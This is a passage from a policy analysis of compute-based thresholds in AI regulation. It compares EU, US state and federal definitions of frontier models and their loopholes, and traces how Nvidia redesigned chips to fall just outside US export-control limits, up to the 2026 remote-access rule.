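*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to make a model more capable while using less training compute. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines, which have since closed some of these loopholes. It also discusses a 2023 US executive order that set a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

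| Technique | How the EU treats it now | Amendment that Pistillo and Villalobos propose |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts if the original developer does it; other companies face the one-third rule | In the US, count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute |
| Distillation and other reuse | Generating private training data counts; training the teacher doesn't | Allow for a saving of up to about ten times |
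| Model expansion | Training before and after the expansion both count | Allow for a saving of 20 to 76 percent |
| Heavy inference compute | Not counted after release | Take it into account alongside training compute |

Developers often use fine-tuning to improve a model at one kind of task. In the three families of models that Pistillo and Villalobos compare, fine-tuning took less than 10 percent of the original compute but could raise test scores considerably, especially on narrow tasks. They chose 15 percent because general performance showed a statistically significant improvement of about 2 percent once fine-tuning reached 14.4 percent of the original compute. The executive order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Under the AI Act it does count, so a developer can't train a model to just under 10^25 operations and then ignore the compute used for fine-tuning. A gap remains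 for other companies, which can use more than twice that 15 percent before they become providers under the Commission's indicator.

**Distillation** leaves a larger gap. A developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. Suppose training the teacher took 9 × 10^25 operations, and the developer uses another 10^24 to generate training data with it and 4 × 10^24 to train the student. The guidelines leave out the teacher's training, so the student's total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. If regulators adjusted for the full tenfold saving in computation, they would treat the student as a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

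The Commission's exclusion does keep small models from being counted as large ones. If the teacher's training counted in full, every student would start at 9 × 10^25 operations, even a tiny model that only drafts replies on a phone. Multiplying the student's own compute by a fixed factor would be less extreme, but the saving varies between students, and tenfold is the upper end. A developer whose student saved only half the compute would have good reason to object to a factor of ten.

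In model expansion, a developer takes a trained model, adds parameters and continues training. The guidelines count the earlier training too, so splitting the work into two stages doesn't in itself lower the count. But expansion can reduce the total computation needed. If a model would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch and expansion saves 40 percent, the developer needs only 9 × 10^24 and stays below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators add the saved operations back to the count.

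Inference compute is the hardest gap in the threshold to close. A model can produce better answers if it reasons for longer, or if it tries a problem many times and keeps the best result. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is normally efficient can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations, below the threshold, might then do what would otherwise take 10^26.

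Such heavy use is too expensive for ordinary chatbot questions, which limits the gap. But someone looking for a single flaw in a bank's software might pay a thousand times the usual price for one answer. Regulators would also find the amendment hard to apply, because the developer of an open-weight model can't know before release how much inference compute its users will buy. Ansari found no inference duties in the EU, US and UK schemes he compared, though the EU does count inference during development, such as when a model generates its own training data.

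Erben and colleagues warn that each new rule about what counts toward the threshold will encourage developers to design models that comply on paper. They also say the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now rely more on synthetic data and on longer reasoning when a model is used.

### How the threshold has aged

Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Later counts conflict. In April 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported 12 "notable" models above the threshold in Epoch's database. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave a total of more than 30. The two counts probably include different kinds of models, since 12 is fewer than the 2024 count. Neither measures how many models the Commission supervises, because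 some may not be on sale in the EU and developers often don't publish their compute.

The number has certainly grown, because developers keep using more compute. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold set near the most advanced models of 2023 would be well below the leading ones by 2025. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, with a review twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

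An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. Ansari's survey from September still gives 10^25 as the figure in force.

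South Korea set a higher compute threshold, 10^26 operations, in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act. The act took effect in January 2026 and imposes safety duties on developers of very large AI systems. Llama 3.1 405B would be well below the Korean threshold.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that improved methods for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, which is a factor of 16 over three years. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations at the end of 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 at the end of 2026. The threshold would then miss new models with an ability that the EU once treated as a systemic risk. Whether those models should still count depends on the law's purpose. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models of the day,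 so a model that only matches the best of 2023 may no longer qualify. However, someone who misuses it can do as much harm as before unless defences have improved.

The nine-month estimate is old and hard to improve. Erben and colleagues say that measuring algorithmic progress by experiment is prohibitively expensive, and ask whether regulators could set aside resources for targeted studies. If methods are now improving faster than the estimate implies, any new threshold the Commission adopts could become outdated sooner than the current one.

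## American frontier-model laws: computing power combined with company size

American lawmakers also count training operations, but they usually set the threshold at 10^26, ten times the EU's figure. They have often added a financial condition, originally based on what the model cost to train and more recently on how much its developer earns or spends.

### Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the order's two definitions. The first described a model with "at least tens of billions of parameters" that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies couldn't easily tell whether a model met that description, so the order directed the Commerce Department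 to write technical conditions and set a temporary test until then.

Under the temporary test, a company had to report on a model if it was trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or ...". Because the test included integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers), a developer couldn't avoid it by changing the model's number format. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or proteins.

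The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one because biological models are much smaller than chatbots. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, reported about 10^24 operations for its 2024 protein model ESM3, ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one. Because the lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, a developer could avoid it by adding ordinary text until sequences made up less than half of the training data. The Commerce Department hadn't finished its own conditions when President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

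### SB 1047 and the objection to size

California's SB 1047 would have gone beyond reporting by requiring developers of "covered models" to assess risks and build in safeguards before release. The state senate's May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The bill would therefore still have covered later models that needed less compute to perform as well, but developers would have had to compare their models with a kind that hardly anyone had built yet.

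After complaints that the bill would hold back innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a cost test. The final bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the second condition now narrowed the definition instead of widening it, because it had become an additional requirement rather than an alternative to the compute threshold.

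The $100 million cost test made no difference at first, because 10^26 operations would cost $130 million at $13 million per 10^25 operations. If cloud prices then halved, the same training would cost $65 million and the model would fall outside the law. At that price, a developer could use about 1.5 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million.

SB 1047 also treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

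Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

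Meeting Newsom's two objections would require different changes. Covering dangerous small models would bring more developers under the rules, including start-ups, while exempting harmless uses of large models would bring in fewer. Rules based on use also do little to control models whose uses nobody can list in advance. But Newsom didn't oppose acting early. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) quotes him as writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

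### SB 53 and the $500 million line

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which still defines models by size but imposes lighter duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a general shift in state bills after SB 1047 from liability to transparency. An imperfect definition does less harm when a company it wrongly covers has to publish a document rather than defend a lawsuit.

In the text published by Counsel Stack, SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in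 the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before releasing it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, it must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

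Legislators added the revenue test to protect start-ups. They later raised it from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold in response to opponents, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's September analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer.

SB 53 leaves out the smaller, specialised models that Newsom had worried about, even though help with biological weapons is one of the catastrophic risks the law is meant to address. It has no lower compute threshold for biology models, and a model trained only on proteins would probably not meet the law's conditions about broad data and general output, however much compute its training used.

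SB 53 also has no separate test for companies that adapt someone else's model. A frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold. A hospital that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it therefore doesn't become a frontier developer just because the original training passed the threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, originally resembled SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered a model produced by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

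The distillation clause addressed a gap in the EU's way of counting. If a developer spent $7 million using a frontier model to train a smaller one, the smaller model would also have counted as a frontier model. But the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A developer that had spent $7 million distilling someone else's model, and had trained nothing else, would not have been covered by them.

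Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to follow California's law. The amended act also puts the heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", with the same $500 million revenue threshold. Both states use revenue only to define that category, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The change matters most for start-ups with large investments but little revenue. A start-up that spent $260 million training a model would have been a large developer under New York's original text, but with so little revenue it does not fall into the amended act's large category.

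### The case for regulating the company

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan would go further and make the company the main trigger for regulation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that the compute used to train a model is becoming a worse guide to what the model can do, partly because developers now get better answers by letting models reason for longer.

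They also argue that some risks depend on how the whole company works, so a law that looks at one model at a time fits them poorly. For example, a developer has to protect its models and research secrets from thieves, and it may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Regulators already treat large banks differently from small ones without first classifying each loan. A trigger such as yearly spending on AI research would also spare universities and most start-ups.

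A company-level trigger would remove some of the loopholes in compute thresholds, because a developer that stopped training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or distilled its best model into a smaller one, would still have the same budget. Ball has also drafted a federal statute that defines "frontier AI research and development" as an activity, based on what the developer intends. Intentions are harder to check than spending. The draft also still relies partly on models, since it treats anyone who substantially modifies a model as the developer of the new version.

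The experts whom Newsom asked for advice after his veto were sceptical of triggers based on the developer. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) object in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a small company can build an influential model and that a test of company size may cover large firms from other industries. They call thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary". Arnold and Bernardo (2025) agree in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that compute combined with other measures is preferable for now.

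The objection about small developers also applies to California's compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues list DeepSeek's R1 among the notable frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold California adopted six months later.

The objection about other industries is strongest against revenue, since a supermarket chain can earn billions without training a model. Spending on AI is a better measure, but the law then has to define AI. A broad definition would include banks' fraud-detection software, and a large bank might spend a billion dollars on that over a few years. Also requiring a company to have trained a frontier model would exclude the bank, which is one reason to combine the two kinds of trigger.

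### The federal bills of 2026

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill copies much of California's wording and adds a third level. It defines a frontier model as "a foundation model that was trained using a quantity of computing power" above a threshold. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives that threshold as 10^26 operations. The higher levels also depend on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

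| Level | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish model reports; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a risk framework; register; yearly outside audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

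Under an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as even an ordinary frontier developer. The July bill dropped that minimum, so a company with no revenue can be a frontier developer.

FRONTIER measures revenue over 36 months and repeats the measurement on the first day of each month, which suits a fast-growing industry better than California's calendar-year measure. A company whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer in California until January 2028. Under FRONTIER, it could meet the revenue threshold for that category early in 2027, though it would then have time to comply.

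The July bill's definition of an affiliate looks like a drafting mistake. California counts companies that control one another "directly or indirectly", but FRONTIER mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the definition might leave out a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly. A court might correct this, but a company could use the wording to argue that its parent's revenue doesn't count toward the total.

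Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the text to follow. Two other proposals appeared at the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals mainly by the powers they would create and describes their subject simply as advanced or frontier AI.

- **FRONTIER**, as revised, would set no binding federal safety standards.
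- **MONITOR**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE**, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, impose limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to model development.

These powers make the definition more important. A California developer that stays just below 10^26 operations avoids some paperwork. Under a licensing system with the same threshold, it would avoid waiting for permission, which could be reason enough to train less. SAFE's limits could also lead the government to restrict compute itself, whereas California only uses compute to determine which developers have duties.

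In August, Trump administration officials completed a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The Center for American Progress describes these as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", wording similar to the EU's. The administration hasn't published the framework, and according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, it is still unclear which models it covers.

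### Four developers under each test

Suppose four American companies train models at a price of $13 million per 10^25 operations.

| | AI giant | Start-up | Retailer | Small lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for its largest model | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 |
| Training cost | $650 million | $260 million | $6.5 million | $1 million |
| Revenue per year | $8 billion | $15 million | $40 billion | $5 million |
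| AI spending over three years | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $10 million |

Revenue was the same in each of the last three years, and all four models are general-purpose unless stated otherwise. The last two rows below show how tests based only on the company would work.

| Test | AI giant | Start-up | Retailer | Small lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Only if its data is mainly biological |
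| SB 1047, final text | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE, original text | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER, July text | Very large | Frontier developer | Not covered | Not covered |
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
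| AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The laws differ most in how they treat the start-up. Its model may be nearly as capable as the giant's, but California doesn't require it to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. The start-up has spent $1.5 billion on AI but earned only $45 million in three years, a little over $5 million short of FRONTIER's large category. It could stay below the threshold by delaying a paid version of its product, though few companies would give up much revenue to avoid an audit.

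If the concern is dangerous models, a test based on revenue alone gets both middle cases wrong, because it covers the retailer and misses the start-up. The spending test does better here only because the retailer spends little on AI. If the retailer spent another $700 million on software that predicts demand and sets delivery routes, the test would cover it too.

Now suppose the retailer downloads a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to train and spends $65 million adding 5 × 10^25 of its own. SB 1047 would have covered the result under its fine-tuning test. SB 53 doesn't make the retailer a frontier developer, because the retailer's own training used only half the threshold. A court could read the July text of FRONTIER as either including or excluding the retailer, because it counts the original training but leaves out California's words about how much compute the person "has used, or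 intends to use".

### Why the threshold should fall, or rise

How lawmakers should update a compute threshold depends on its purpose. To keep covering models with a certain ability, they have to lower the threshold as training methods improve, but to cover only the leading models, they have to raise it as developers use more compute.

The two approaches diverge quickly, even under older estimates that better methods double what a given amount of compute can achieve every nine months and that the leaders' compute grows fourfold each year.

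| Year | Same ability as 10^26 operations in 2024 | Same position relative to the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2025 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After three years, the second threshold is about a thousand times the first. A legislature that keeps its threshold at 10^26 ends up with neither of these. As with the EU's figure, the law covers more models that trail the leaders and misses efficient new ones.

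A lower threshold makes sense if the worry is a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, which is just as dangerous in a cheap model. A higher threshold makes sense if the worry is that the newest models will have abilities nobody has seen before, and it also keeps the number of regulated companies manageable. Arnold and Bernardo warn that a threshold can cover large models that have proved harmless while missing small dangerous ones. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, because raising it misses more of the dangerous models and lowering it covers more of the harmless ones.

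| Law or bill | Who can change the compute test | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Commerce Department | Either |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Nobody needs to; it compares models with those of 2024 | Down, in effect |
| SB 1047, final text | A state agency, from 2027 | Either, but the $100 million minimum stays |
| SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | Either, but the advice aims at leading models |
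| S. 4825, the Sanders bill | Treasury, as training methods improve | Down |
| FRONTIER, July text | A Commerce Department official | Up only |

The final SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency replace the compute thresholds from 2027, although Arnold and Bernardo say the bill had no updating mechanism except for inflation. According to LegiPlex's summary, the agency would have had to issue regulations every year, with a board's approval. Only the legislature could have changed the cost minimum, apart from adjustments for inflation.

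FRONTIER's instructions for setting thresholds are hard to reconcile. The official must set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official may only "increase" it. The bill also defines catastrophic risk by amounts of harm that stay the same as the leading models improve, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

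Supporters could defend the one-way power by noting that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a weapon only if that help isn't publicly available. Once anyone can get the same help from a free model, a new model that offers it adds no catastrophic risk under the definition, so older abilities gradually stop counting. This defense doesn't work for dangerous abilities that efficient new models have but that aren't publicly available.

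### What an agency may redefine

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an American agency's regulation can clarify a definition in a statute but generally can't override it. If Congress writes a threshold of 10^26 operations into a law and gives nobody the power to change it, an agency can explain how to count operations but can't lower the threshold to 10^25.

Two recent changes in the Supreme Court's approach have further limited federal agencies' freedom to interpret laws. In 2024, the court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. A court might therefore reject an agency's attempt to apply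 a law about a few frontier developers to thousands of companies.

Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to set a number, as S. 4825 does. Legislators often hesitate to do this because they fear the agency will go too far. Arnold and Bernardo suggest regular reviews and a clause that states the purpose of any change. Their sample clause would let a regulator cover "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or models that substantially increase a particular risk. Because either purpose would be enough, the regulator could raise or lower the number, and the clause limits the regulator less than it seems to.

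Under a federal bill from 2025, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would prevent an agency from expanding its own powers, but passing a joint resolution is almost as hard as passing a new law.

The July version of FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Suppose a developer trains an efficient model with 6 × 10^25 operations and finds that it can plan attacks on power grids. The bill wouldn't count it as a frontier model, so the secretary couldn't use the emergency power to stop its release, and the official in charge of the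 threshold couldn't lower the threshold.

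## Chip export controls and products redesigned to fall below the limit

Laws that define AI models by training compute are too new for anyone to know how developers will respond, so arguments about them rest mostly on predictions. Chip export controls have a longer record. The United States has used technical thresholds to restrict sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and Nvidia, the main maker of those chips, has repeatedly designed products that fall just outside the restrictions.

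### What the 2022 rule covered

The controls come from an agency in the US Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export advanced chips to China, and the agency planned to refuse most applications. It wanted to limit China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

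- **Processing performance.** Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800.
- **Link speed.** It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting its memory.

The first condition multiplies speed by bits because a chip can usually do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 600 trillion 8-bit ones, scores 4,800 either way. The second condition reflects how developers train large models. They split the work among thousands of chips, which constantly have to exchange results.

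The drafters anticipated some forms of avoidance. The rule covered any chip that was "programmable" to reach the link speed, so a maker couldn't avoid it by slowing the links with software that the buyer could change back. It also treated the highest speed given in the maker's manuals or brochures as the chip's actual speed. A maker that understated this speed would be advertising a slower chip to all its customers.

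### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. About a month after the rule took effect, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, and the H800 followed in March 2023. Nvidia's specifications for the main server versions show the changes.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 312 trillion | 989 trillion | 989 trillion |
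| Multiplied by 16 bits | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,824 | 15,824 |
| Main link, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| Licence needed under the 2022 rule | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The new chips matched the originals on the first condition but did not meet the second. Nvidia also sharply cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic performance, which physics simulations need and AI training rarely uses. The H800 was therefore much less useful for simulating weapons, one of the agency's concerns, than for training AI.

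The effect of the slower links depended on the job. Suppose H100s spend 80 seconds of every 100 calculating and 20 exchanging data over these links. On H800s the exchange would take 45 seconds, so the same work would take 125 seconds and the chips would run at 80 percent of the H100's speed. A job that fits on one chip isn't slowed because it doesn't use the links. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by having chips calculate while data is in transit.

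DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The model competed with Llama 3.1 405B on less than a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. They would have needed some of those units on H100s too, so the H800's slower links probably made training less efficient, but only to a degree that a skilled team could manage.

### Total processing performance and performance density

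In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the agency dropped link speed, the feature around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. The new definition relies on two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

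performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

TPP is essentially the 2022 measure under a new name. The H800's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4.

The rule sorts chips into two tiers. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily and Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles, set out the thresholds.

| Tier | TPP | Density |
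|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

By default, the agency refused licences to send upper-tier chips to China. For lower-tier chips, an exporter could notify the agency and ship them if the agency didn't object. The A800 and H800 were in the upper tier based on their total processing performance (TPP) alone.

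The agency added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. If a maker split the H800's design into four, each piece would have a TPP of 3,956, below 4,800, but a buyer could put four on one board to get the original performance. Each piece would still have a density of 19.4, however, which would keep it in the upper tier. To lower the density, the maker has to use more silicon for the same performance, which raises the cost of each chip.

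According to CSET, the definition also broadened to cover high-performing gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips, as well as those needed to train frontier models. The rule exempts a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker hasn't "designed or marketed" it for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, had a TPP of about 5,285, so it did not qualify. By the end of 2023 Nvidia had announced the RTX 4090D for China, with a TPP of about 4,708, 2 percent below the limit. The exemption depends partly on how the maker describes its product, and a buyer can still put gaming cards in a server.

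### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a chip as large as the H100's. It falls outside the lower tier because its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400 and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2. A smaller chip with the same TPP would have exceeded the density limit, so Nvidia had to use a large chip and leave much of its capacity idle.

| | H100 | H20 |
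|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Main link, gigabytes per second | 900 | 900 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 |
| Memory speed, gigabytes per second | 3,350 | 4,000 |

The H20 has the H100's full link speed because the rule no longer limited it. It also has more memory than the H100, and faster memory. Memory speed matters when a company runs a finished model because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H100 can read them about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times. The H20 could therefore be almost a fifth faster when serving one user at a time, even though it has 15 percent of the H100's TPP. The H100 is faster when processing long prompts or serving many users at once, because calculation then becomes the bottleneck.

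In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of the fast stacked memory that such chips use, under a new category, 3A090.c (see Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). The category excludes memory already built into a processor, so a Chinese company needed a licence to buy the memory alone but could buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it.

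### Changing the licences and keeping the definition

The government restricted the H20 without rewriting the definition. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or link speed, required a licence. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

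In January, the Federal Register (2026) published a rule that lets officials consider licences for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,824 and a memory speed of 4,800, so Nvidia could now sell it with a licence. Its TPP is more than three times the upper tier's threshold and nearly seven times that of the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to avoid needing a licence.

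Under the conditions, shipments of each product to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. The text in the Federal Register also requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment's technical capabilities before it leaves the United States.

Factories that make chips to other companies' designs may not know how a customer's chip will perform. Under a rule from January 2025, they must presume that an advanced chip is in the upper tier unless someone shows otherwise. For exports in 2027, one way to do so is to show that the chip has no high-bandwidth memory and fewer than 35 billion transistors, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The limit rises to 40 billion from 2029. Transistor count is a less precise indicator of performance than TPP, but a factory or packaging company can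 estimate it from the chip itself.

### Renting chips, and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company could also use restricted chips by renting them in another country. Even a precise definition of a restricted chip didn't prevent this, because supplying computing power over a network didn't count as an export. The agency had decided this in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

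The controls already included one test based on use. The 2022 rule restricted chips for "supercomputers", but only those in China or on their way there. It defined a supercomputer as a system that reaches 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended controls on the use of chips to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Since 2023, licence requirements for chip sales have depended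 on where the buyer is headquartered, and *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports guidance from May that these requirements apply to subsidiaries wherever they are.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, equivalent to about 758 H100s or about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Because the limit is on total performance rather than the number of chips, it doesn't loosen when chips improve.

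DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, well over the limit. But the limit applies to capacity at any one time, while the thresholds for model training are based on total operations. A company could rent 758 H100s and match the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3 in about five months without exceeding the limit.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. So a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the sites would exchange data slowly, but it would work well for running copies of a finished model.

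The rule also covers changes of use. A data centre that bought its chips to serve European customers needs a licence before it starts supplying Chinese customers above the limit. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Operators have to keep checking who owns their customers and how much computing power those customers use, whereas under a product test an exporter only has to check a chip's specifications once.

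The agency exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose posts for social media users, because it doesn't consider them the same threat. The exemption makes the rule less over-inclusive but harder to enforce. A social media company can use the same chips for recommendations and for language models. An operator that rents out whole servers may not see what runs on them, so a customer could falsely describe a training cluster as a recommender system.

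Early reports suggest that the rule has affected the market. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips had gone up for sale, a surge that GPU Mart attributed to the rule. A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians, so some chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent may end up with buyers the controls were meant to exclude altogether. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, add that banks have reportedly paused loans for data centres with Chinese tenants. They also note that a gap remains, because Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

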